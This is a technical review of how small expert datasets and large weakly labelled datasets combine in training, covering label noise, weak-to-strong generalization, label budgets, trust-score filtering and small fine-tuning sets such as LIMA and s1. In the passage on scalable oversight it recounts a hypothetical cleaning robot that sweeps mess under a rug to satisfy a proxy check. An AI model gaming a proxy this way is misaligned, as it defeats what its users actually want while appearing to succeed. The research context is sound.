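# How small expert datasets and large weak datasets combine in training

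## What expert data and weak data are, and how they are combined

AI models learn from examples, nearly all of which are cheap to collect. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, code repositories and other models' output. A very small part is *expert data*, which includes text that specialists wrote, answers they checked and labels they assigned. The rest is *weak data*, which is abundant but noisy, loosely relevant or unreliably labelled. Depending on how developers combine the two, the expert data can shape what the finished model knows and does, or have no effect on it.

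### A thousand good labels beside a hundred thousand cheap ones

Suppose a company wants a model that predicts whether a snippet of code has a security flaw. Security engineers label 1,000 snippets, all correctly. A small, older model labels another 100,000 and gets 80% of them right. The company then trains on a shuffled mix of both sets. The engineers' labels make up just under 1% of the 101,000 examples, and early in training they have about that share of the total influence on the model's weights.

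Whether this is a problem depends on how the 20,000 mistakes are distributed. If they fall at random, the training set holds about four right labels for every wrong one for any type of snippet. The usual training objective favours a model that matches the frequencies in its data, so a model that learns general patterns rather than memorising each snippet assigns about 80% probability to the right answer. Because the right answer is always the likelier of the two, picking the likelier one gives nearly perfect accuracy. The engineers' labels only raise the 80% to 80.2%, so the company didn't need to pay for them.

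Suppose instead that the mistakes all have one cause: a fifth of the snippets contain a timing bug, and the older model marks all of them safe. The overall error rate is still 20%. But the training set now has 20,000 wrong labels and about 200 right ones for timing bugs, so a model that matches those frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Even to raise that to 50%, the company would have to give each engineer's label a hundred times the weight of one of the older model's.

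In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network still reached 91% accuracy. They attribute this to the updates from random labels roughly cancelling within a batch of examples, while the updates from correct labels add up. When they skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, accuracy held until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

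Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured the cancelling directly. They compared the directions in which individual examples push an untrained model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Pairs of clean examples averaged 0.52, and pairs of corrupted examples averaged 0.001. Systematic mislabelling, such as would label every wolf a husky, caused a "catastrophic drop" in a classifier's accuracy that random errors had not caused.

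The filtering looks weaker in language models. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copies frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct version. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, an 86-million-parameter model put 59% on the correct version, and three smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions consistently followed a single false rule, the 86-million-parameter model put 48.8% on the correct version, which is also no preference (the small shortfall comes from the length of the answers). When the false rule outnumbered the true one by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. These models are tiny by current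 standards, so the 59% may not carry over to larger ones. The result for consistent errors held in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that in linear models, a student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and can filter out the rest, so "systematic" is a slightly loose description of the harmful errors. In two constructed cases, the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. A few clean labels can reveal which case a developer is in, while no amount of unlabelled data is guaranteed to do so. Expert labels can therefore be used to decide which weak sources to trust, as well as for training.

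### What kind of expert data, and what the weak data does to it

The engineers supply *better labels on the same inputs*. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, study this kind of data almost in isolation, using yes-or-no language tasks. They assume that a cheap label costs a tenth as much as a good one. The best split between the two depends on the budget.

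Expert data can also be unlabelled text that is *denser or cleaner*, with more worth learning per token. Most experiments on mixing use this kind, nearly always in the form of a stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mix a scarce target text with abundant generic text. The target texts are German, French or Swahili web pages, specialised collections such as mathematical web pages and scientific papers, or the part of a web crawl that a quality classifier ranks highest. Specialists wrote only some of this text, so readers have to judge each time whether a result about, for example, German web pages carries over to a toxicologist's case notes.

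The remaining kind is *demonstrations of behaviour*. Someone writes a prompt and the reply a good assistant would give, and the model learns to imitate it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists this as an existing method for aligning models with human intentions, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and notes that such methods rely on high-quality supervision. A demonstration may contain few new facts. It mostly teaches the model how to act, such as when to refuse or how to admit doubt, so the way to test whether it worked is to check what the model does.

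Weak data can relate to any of these in three ways. It *agrees* when it favours the same answer on average despite its errors, like the cheap code labels with random mistakes. It is *silent* when it contains nothing relevant, as with an English web crawl and Swahili grammar. It *contradicts* when it consistently favours a different answer, like the labels on timing bugs, or a million rude forum replies combined with a few hundred polite demonstrations. One dataset can do all three on different questions.

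Irrelevant data and contradictory data affect training differently, so they shouldn't be grouped together as "dilution". Rolnick and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories and varied where the bad examples came from. Mislabelled photographs from the same collection hurt most. Photographs of other things, with random labels from the ten categories, did about half as much harm. Images of pure static did no appreciable harm, however many were added. Irrelevant data doesn't push the model towards a wrong answer, but it does make expert examples less frequent in a run of a given length, and the model may forget them during a long stretch without any.

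### How training works

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions miss the right labels or the actual next tokens. It then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, one update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

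Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B$ for the number of examples in the batch, and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, hence the minus sign. The weight $w_i$ is normally 1. The *learning rate* $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. (Practical optimisers also rescale the gradients by their recent history, which the formula leaves out.)

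Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run. For the German–English model Soofi S, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) held the rate at 0.001 for 20 trillion tokens, then lowered it to 0.00001 over the next 5 trillion (*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). Each update averages over about 25 million tokens, so a specialist's 5,000-token article makes up about one five-thousandth of the tokens in an update.

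Training starts with *pretraining*, a long stage on general text. *Midtraining* is shorter and uses a mixture richer in high-quality text, before the model learns to act as an assistant. The term has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025). *Fine-tuning* comes next and uses a comparatively small dataset, often of prompts and desired answers. It may teach the model something new, or it may only bring out knowledge the model already has (*elicitation*). To reduce what the model forgets in a late stage, developers can mix general data back in (*replay*).

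The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for all later training of the Olmo 3 family, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or about 0.7% of the total. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens for later training, compared with 11.2 trillion for earlier training, or about 0.3%. Expert-written text is an even smaller fraction, since the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data includes many synthetic examples. The stages have also become less distinct, because Olmo 3 includes instruction data in midtraining and Soofi S includes it from pretraining onwards.

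### Share, repetitions and the developer's four choices

Two numbers describe how much expert data a run contains. The *share*, $h$, is the fraction of all training tokens (or examples) that come from the expert data. The *repetitions*, $r$, are the number of times the model passes over the expert data in the course of training. Sedova and colleagues connect them:

$$r = h \times D_{\text{total}} / D_{\text{target}}$$

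$D_{\text{total}}$ is the length of the run in tokens, and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the number of unique expert tokens. If a 30-billion-token run gives a 2% share to a set of 50 million expert tokens, that share is 600 million tokens, so the model goes through the expert set 12 times. A single pass would take only 0.17% of the run.

The formula also shows why a share means little without the run length. At 2% of a 3-trillion-token run, the model would make 1,200 passes over the same 50 million tokens. To stay at 12 passes, the developer would have to cut the share to 0.02%. Sedova and colleagues describe a trade-off in which too small a share gives the model little exposure to the target text, while too large a share repeats the text so often that the model memorises it.

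A developer with a fixed expert set has four things to choose, and each corresponds to a part of the update formula. The share sets how many of the $B$ examples in a typical batch are expert ones. Repetition is how often the same example returns, and the share determines it once the run length and the expert set are fixed. Loosening the definition of "expert" to admit more text lets the developer change one without the other. *Upsampling* means showing expert examples more often than their natural frequency. Pretraining for Soofi S made 8.4 passes over its scarce top-tier German crawl and two to six over most of its better English web text, and skipped the medium-quality tiers.

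Raising the weight $w_i$ of expert examples is called *upweighting*, and it makes each of those examples move the model more. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that doubling an example's weight is equivalent to showing it twice, so long as every update uses the whole dataset. In practice, updates use small batches, and the two methods differ because one heavily weighted example causes a single large change to the model, while many copies cause small, regular changes.

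Placement is the choice of $t$, the point in the run at which the expert examples are added. It determines both the learning rate used for those examples and how much other training follows them. Droste and colleagues saved the data they considered most valuable for the part of the run when the learning rate falls.

### What "washed out" looks like in a measurement

Expert data is *washed out* when it leaves no measurable trace in the finished model's knowledge or behaviour. To check for this, the company could train a second model without the engineers' labels and give both models the same test. Equal scores alone don't show that the expert data washed out. If the weak labels had only random errors, both models score near 100% and the engineers' work was redundant. The engineers' knowledge has washed out if the weak labels got every timing bug wrong and both models score near zero on those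 bugs. The test therefore has to cover cases where the expert data and the weak data differ. If more training follows the expert stage, the company has to run the test both right after that stage and at the end, because later training can erase the trace.

Such a test needs expert labels that then can't be used for training. If the company holds back 200 of its 1,000, about 40 will be timing bugs, so a ten-point gap between the two models is a difference of four snippets, which could easily be chance. The result also depends on how the test is scored. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model looks 87% reliable when the test compares each correct answer with a single wrong one. The correct answers hold the 59% reported above when they are compared with every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced.

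### Where the question comes from

Two lines of research led to combining expert and weak data. One is weak supervision, the branch of machine learning that trains on imperfect labels because good ones are too expensive. One of its methods estimates each labeller's reliability from how often the labellers agree, an idea for which Li and Cai cite Dawid and Skene (1979). This works well when labellers make mistakes independently, but it can't detect a mistake they all share, because they still agree with each other.

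The other line of work comes from AI safety, where Dario Amodei and colleagues named the problem of *scalable oversight* in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In their example, a cleaning robot's true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for hours, which is impractical to measure for every training example. The robot therefore trains mostly on a proxy that is quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, with only limited access to the true objective. They suggested combining a few slow evaluations with many quick ones, and proposed a first experiment that reveals the reward in only 10% of episodes. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug satisfies the proxy every time, so the proxy's error is systematic and more proxy data won't fix it. Mallen and Belrose treat the same problem as a question of how cheaply a developer can get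 good supervision.

Researchers and developers have since arrived at roughly three approaches. One is to rely mainly on the abundant weak data, since its random errors cancel and a capable model may already know most of what the experts would teach it. Another is to train on a small expert set last, when the model already has general knowledge and little later training can weaken the set's effect. The third is to spread the expert data through training from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends this, advising developers to "incorporate it as early in training as possible." In practice, developers mix these approaches. For example, Soofi S was trained on repeated copies of its scarce German text throughout pretraining, and the German share of the data then more than doubled, largely with new text, as the learning rate fell.

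## The case for letting weak data do most of the work

If the random errors in weak data cancel out and a capable model has already learned most of what experts would teach it, expert labels are worth buying only where the weak data leaves the model uncertain or wrong, or where the developer needs to find out which weak labels to trust.

### What it costs to average out errors

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved how many random errors a deep network can tolerate. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and each label is wrong with probability $p$, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. The right label then turns up with probability $1-p$ and each wrong one with probability $p/(K-1)$, so the right label leads whenever

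$$p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes, certain deep networks approach the best accuracy any classifier could reach as the training set grows, even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues came just inside this limit when they mixed 100 random labels with each clean label for handwritten digits. The correct digit then had 10.9% of the labels, and each wrong digit had 9.9%.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and in practice it takes a lot. With 10 random labels per clean one, the digit network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy; with 50, it needed about 10,000. The whole training set therefore grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. Sampling theory gives nearly the same number. With $\alpha$ random labels per clean one, the correct label's lead over the others shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+\alpha)$, and detecting a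 lead half as large takes four times as many examples. The total should then grow in proportion to $(1+\alpha)^2$, a factor of 21 here.

So random errors are harmless only if a developer has plenty of data, and Rolnick and colleagues found that clean labels always beat the same number of noisy ones. Their noise was also artificial, because the wrong label depended at most on which digit the image showed and never on anything else about the image. Real labellers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of input, such as long documents or unusual code.

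### What a capable model adds

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested labels with more realistic errors. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those weak labels alone. A copy of the large model fine-tuned on true labels served as the ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

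$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as sentiment and commonsense reasoning, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, it was usually about 10%. Of the three settings, this is the closest to the judgements developers want from experts about a model's behaviour, so the weak labels worked worst where good substitutes for expert labels would be most useful. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that rewards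 the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues explain this as elicitation, meaning that the weak labels indicate which task the developer wants done, and the model already has the skill from pretraining. However, pretraining text contains plenty of human work on tasks like these, and they warn that skills beyond human level may be harder to elicit this way.

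The result also depends on the kind of errors in the labels. A student can learn to give the right answer or its supervisor's answer, and the supervisor's answer always fits the labels better. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error type by keeping the error rate the same and changing which labels were wrong. In one experiment, the supervisors used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisors. When random flips replaced those mistakes, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme version, every prompt contained the weak supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to 5%.

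More weak data can make the student worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels was highest gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because their set-up allows no true labels, but a developer with a small expert set could use it to decide when to stop. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its framework, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right function, however much data there is.

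More encouragingly, larger student models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so. It isn't clear that this would hold for human labellers, because their kinds of mistakes appear many times in a language model's training text.

Researchers have refined the findings of these experiments in the three years since. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. It proposes that this happens because the two models have different knowledge, and tests the explanation on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Li and Cai cite the work as evidence that the teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much the student gains.

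The largest improvement came in 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. No student trained on true labels, but true labels still guided the choice of method, because the agents could make unlimited submissions and each was scored against those labels. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production training, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Weak labels can nearly match true ones on a given dataset, but there is still no method that achieves this reliably.

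### Ten cheap labels or one good one

Developers can usually afford some good labels but must decide how many to buy. To study this choice, Mallen and Belrose put a price on each kind of label. In their main experiments, true labels, which stand in for expert ones, cost \$1 each and weak labels cost \$0.10 each, in fictional dollars. The weak labels come from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the student is Llama-3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The student trains on weak labels until its performance on held-out weak labels stops improving. It then trains on a separate set of true labels, again until it stops improving. The held-out labels count towards the budget in both stages.

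The table gives the best split found at each budget, averaged over three language tasks. The purchase amounts are calculated from the prices and are approximate.

| Budget | Best fraction of weak labels | What this buys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 1.0 | 170 weak | 60% |
| \$65 | 1.0 | 650 weak | 70% |
| \$257 | 0.9 | 1,200 weak, 135 true | 77% |
| \$1,025 | 0.3 | 420 weak, 980 true | 82% |
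| \$4,097 | 0 | 4,100 true | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose divide the budgets into three regimes. In the *quantity-dominant* regime, up to about \$65, the developer can't buy enough labels of either kind to finish training the student, so every dollar should go to weak ones. In the *quality-dominant* regime, the developer can buy enough true labels to finish training and should buy nothing else. The *mixed* regime is in between, where the developer can afford enough weak labels but not enough true ones.

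In the mixed regime at \$257, the first weak labels move the student towards the task because they are right more often than wrong, and ten of them improve it more than one true label would. After several hundred, the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, including some of their errors, and one true label improves it more than ten further weak ones. If the developer had bought only true labels from the start, 257 would have been too few to train the student properly. After the weak stage, about 135 are enough to improve it further, because the student can already do much of the task and only needs correction.

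The fractions count labels, so they overstate the weak data's share of the cost. At \$257, weak labels are 90% of the labels bought but only about half of the cost. At \$1,025, they are about 4% of the cost. Mallen and Belrose describe budgets from \$1,024 upwards as quality-dominant, although their table still has a weak fraction of 0.3 at \$1,025. The discrepancy amounts to about \$40 of labels.

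A larger problem with the prices is that the small model first trained on 8,000 true labels before producing its weak ones. At \$1 each, those true labels would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The results therefore apply more to a developer who already has a cheap labeller, such as an older model or a pool of non-specialists, than to one who would have to build it.

Using the true labels on the examples the student was least certain about after the weak stage raised accuracy at \$257 from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error. Putting two worked examples in each prompt helped more at \$65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%, and it hardly mattered whether those examples were labeled correctly. The confidence term that worked well for Burns and colleagues didn't help here, and it hadn't helped their own smaller students either.

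Larger models needed fewer true labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, even 1,024 true labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although its earlier training as an assistant may have made the task unusually easy. This supports the claim that capable models already contain much of the right answer. But it also weakens the argument for buying weak labels, which are unnecessary if ten true labels are enough. Mallen and Belrose conclude that, for a given budget, weak labels are a better purchase for smaller models.

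Work on other kinds of data fits parts of this pattern. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) compares ways of labelling street photographs to train a model to recognise which pixels belong to which object. Outlining everything precisely takes 150 hours per 100 photographs, while scribbling a line on each object takes 3.6 hours. With 109 hours to spend, an annotator can outline about 73 photographs or scribble on about 3,000, and the scribbles gave results 18.5% better. They also came close to the results from 4,463 hours of outlining. A scribble leaves some pixels unlabelled, but those it covers mostly have the right label, so scribbles rarely conflict with precise labels.

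*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) measures how much a few good examples help when the rest are weak, with model-written examples standing in for weak data. It fixes the training set at 5,000 examples and varies how many are human-written. Models trained with 125 human-written examples (2.5%) were reliably better at checking facts and answering questions than models trained with none. This favours using mostly weak data with a few good examples included.

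*Weaker Than You Think* (2023) is the most direct challenge to this case. Many methods that supposedly learn from weak labels alone also use a set of clean labels, for example to decide when to stop training. In the study, models fine-tuned directly on those clean labels beat the weak-supervision methods in almost all cases. On most datasets, a little over ten clean labels per class was enough to do so. Mallen and Belrose, by contrast, found that weak labels were the better purchase at budgets that would have bought 65 true ones. A likely reason for the difference is the quality of the weak labels. Weak supervision often relies on hand-written rules, while Mallen and Belrose's weak labels came from a small model trained on 8,000 true labels.

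In the linear models Li and Cai analyse, using weak and clean labels together beats every method that uses clean labels alone when two conditions hold: there are few clean labels relative to the complexity of the task, and some combination of the weak sources captures most of the right answer. A bigger pretrained model has less left to learn, so fewer tasks should meet the first condition.

### Using expert labels to judge the weak ones

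A developer with 1,000 expert-labeled examples and 100,000 weakly labeled ones can use the expert labels to work out when the weak source is wrong. The expert labels then affect how the model learns from all 100,000 weak examples, whereas training on them directly would affect the model through only 1,000 examples.

The oldest way of doing this is to correct the loss. The developer runs the weak labeller on examples the experts have already labelled and counts how often an example of true class $i$ gets the weak label $j$. These frequencies form a table, $T_{ij}$. During training, the model's predicted probabilities $p_i(x)$ pass through the table before the comparison with the weak label:

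$$\ell(x, j) = -\log \sum_i T_{ij}\, p_i(x)$$

A low loss now means that the model's prediction, after the labeller's usual mistakes, would have produced the label in the data.

This works if the mistakes depend only on the true class. In the earlier example of security flaws, the older model marked every timing bug as safe. If timing bugs are 40% of all flaws, the table records that the older model misses 40% of flaws, as though it missed them at random. But the student can learn to recognise snippets with timing bugs, and because they are all labelled "safe", the corrected loss is still lowest when the student classifies them as safe. A separate table for timing code would show that the older model labels it "safe" whether or not it has a bug. The loss on that code would then favour neither answer, and the student would have to learn the right one from expert labels or pretraining.

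*REALM* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for assuming a fixed table and for needing either a clean set or strong assumptions about the noise. It instead learns during training how reliable each annotator is, using no clean labels. Avoiding clean labels is risky. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical weak labels, where the student improves on its supervisor in one and does worse in the other. Without clean labels, no method of telling the cases apart does better than chance in both. A fairly small number of clean labels resolves this, because the number needed to choose between weak sources depends on the number of sources, not on the size of the student's representation.

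Instead of correcting the loss, a developer can weight each weak example. A fixed extra weight on the expert data is simpler, but its effect tends to fade over a long training run. Some methods check during training whether learning from a weak example would also lower the loss on the expert examples, and give it no weight if it wouldn't. *Jointly Improving Language Understanding and Generation with Quality-Weighted Weak Supervision* (Chang, Demberg and Marin, 2021) used separate models to set the weights. The task was to turn structured records about restaurants into sentences, and sentences back into records. The study started with as few as ten human-written pairs and used GPT-2 to produce about 500,000 more. Models trained on the human pairs then scored every pair between 0 and 1, according to whether they could predict the sentence from the record about as well as the record from the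 sentence. During training, the size of each update was multiplied by the pair's score. With ten human pairs, the quality score of the generated sentences rose from 0.26 for a model trained on those pairs alone to 0.49. With about 2,000 human pairs, or 5% of the human data, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.78.

A more recent version filters the weak labels instead of weighting them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, proceed as follows:

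1. A small "teacher" model answers questions whose true answers are available, and the developer marks each of its answers right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the developer records the teacher's internal activations at the last word it produced. A small network learns to predict from these activations whether the answer is right.
3. The teacher answers a large set of new questions that have no labels, and the network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1.
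4. The developer keeps the answers with the highest scores and fine-tunes the larger student on them.

On multiple-choice questions about science and social situations, a teacher with 1 billion parameters was right 43% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% with no fine-tuning, 74.7% after fine-tuning on a random sample of the teacher's answers, and 80.9% after fine-tuning on a filtered set of trusted answers. Fine-tuning on the same number of true answers gave 81.2%. Filtering worked less well on chess puzzles, where students of the same size reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with true ones.

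The grader also needs a fair number of labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how often the grader ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On chess puzzles, the figure was 76% with 100 labelled examples, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. A developer with only 100 expert labels would have a rather poor grader.

Quality classifiers apply the same idea to web text. Experts, or a language model following written criteria, rate a sample of pages, and a developer trains a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. The classifier then scores the rest of the crawl, and the developer trains the main model on the pages that score above a cut-off. The experts may write very little of the training text, but their idea of a good page affects all of it. The developer chooses the cut-off separately, and a lower one that admits more pages can work better than repeating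 only the very best pages many times.

### What the grader misses

One objection is that a grader trained on few examples will miss errors that those examples don't include. Suppose the weak labeller always mislabels one kind of snippet, which makes up one in every thousand. A random sample of 1,000 expert-labelled snippets has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and a grader trained on such a sample may well approve the wrong labels. Filtering can also increase such errors' share of the training set. If the grader throws out half of the 100,000 cheap labels but keeps all 20,000 mislabelled timing bugs, their share doubles from 20% to 40%.

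Uzunoğlu and colleagues report signs of this in their own graders. After training on one set of exam questions, the graders ranked answers to some science questions almost perfectly, but scored only 69% to 76% on questions about social situations. They did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. They also favoured easier chess puzzles. Easy puzzles didn't account for the benefit to larger students, since the 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 35.9% with a random sample of equal difficulty. But the filter still tends to remove hard cases, which are mostly what developers hire experts for.

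Asking experts to label the examples where the student's predictions are uncertain won't reliably expose a blind spot either. A student trained on thousands of timing bugs marked "safe" will label them safe with high confidence, so the method wouldn't send them to the experts.

The reply is that a developer can test the grader on fresh expert labels from the data it will actually filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this by choosing the trust score above which to keep an answer. If a fraction $\hat r$ of the $n$ labelled answers above that score are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate is no higher than

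$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

They looked for the lowest cut-off that kept this bound at or below 10%. It retained 16.1% of the answers, and the measured error rate did stay below 10%. (Strictly, the guarantee applies to a cut-off chosen in advance, so trying several weakens it.)

Even if the experts find no mistakes, such a test needs about 150 labels under this formula to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 1%. Sharper formulas reduce the 15,000 to about 300. All of these formulas bound the average error, so a set that passes at 10% could still have every timing bug mislabeled if timing bugs make up 5% of the set. To rule that out, the experts have to name the kinds of cases they worry about and check a separate sample of each.

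Training directly on the expert labels doesn't remove the gap, since a model can't learn about timing bugs from 1,000 labels that include none. However, a faulty grader leaves wrong labels in the training set, and the model keeps learning from them. Once the experts find the mistake, the developer can delete those labels or add correct ones, which have more influence if the model sees them after the wrong ones.

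## The case for a small expert set placed last

If a developer trains on the expert data last, the data's share of the run matters much less, because it can fill every batch of the final stage. Mallen and Belrose trained their student models in this order. The argument is stronger for language models, because pretraining has already taught them to do what the experts want, along with many other things, so a few careful examples at the end only have to select which of these the model does. On this view, the quality and position of the examples matter more than their number.

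### A thousand prompts and answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for placing a small expert set last in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 of these from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200. From Stack Exchange they chose highly rated questions with their top answers, and dropped answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. The set is therefore a stand-in for expert demonstrations, since most of it is popular forum posts that the researchers selected. The prompts cover many subjects, but the answers share the style of a helpful assistant.

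Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading chatbots of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, while removing the quality filters lowered them by half a point on a six-point scale.

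Based on this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which of the many formats it knows to use with people. If so, a small set should be enough for fine-tuning.

### Style improves first

All of those tests measured which answers people or chatbots liked. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, counted right answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

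$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor, and the curves showed no early plateau.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, it did prefer the more accurate copy. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. The hypothesis holds up fairly well for format, but these models needed many more examples to get the answers right.

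### Long reasoning from a thousand worked solutions

The idea came back in early 2025, when two groups used about a thousand examples to train a model to reason at length before answering. Until then, developers had mostly produced such models with large-scale reinforcement learning.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 difficult questions and had a Gemini model write its reasoning for each. They dropped badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this sample in 26 minutes. The table gives the resulting model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, along with scores for other training sets.

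| Fine-tuning set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% |
| Random sample of the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% |
| Selected sample | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek's set, for its own 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The model trained on the whole pool solved only one more of the competition's 30 problems than the model trained on the selected sample. Making the selected-sample model think for longer, by replacing its end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait", raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

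The stand-in for expert data here is another model's reasoning, and an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the model still improved. This suggests that the examples were not mainly teaching mathematics, although a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps.

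In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 817 problems and reached 57.1% on the same competition. They started from tens of millions of candidates and removed those that strong models could solve easily. The solutions came from people and several models, and the researchers studied them to identify features of good ones, such as frequent checking of intermediate results. The same Qwen model scored 50.2% when trained on 114,000 less carefully selected examples of long reasoning. When trained on 100,000 mathematics solutions from an older collection, it scored only 6.5%, below the 16.5% the researchers measured before any fine-tuning.

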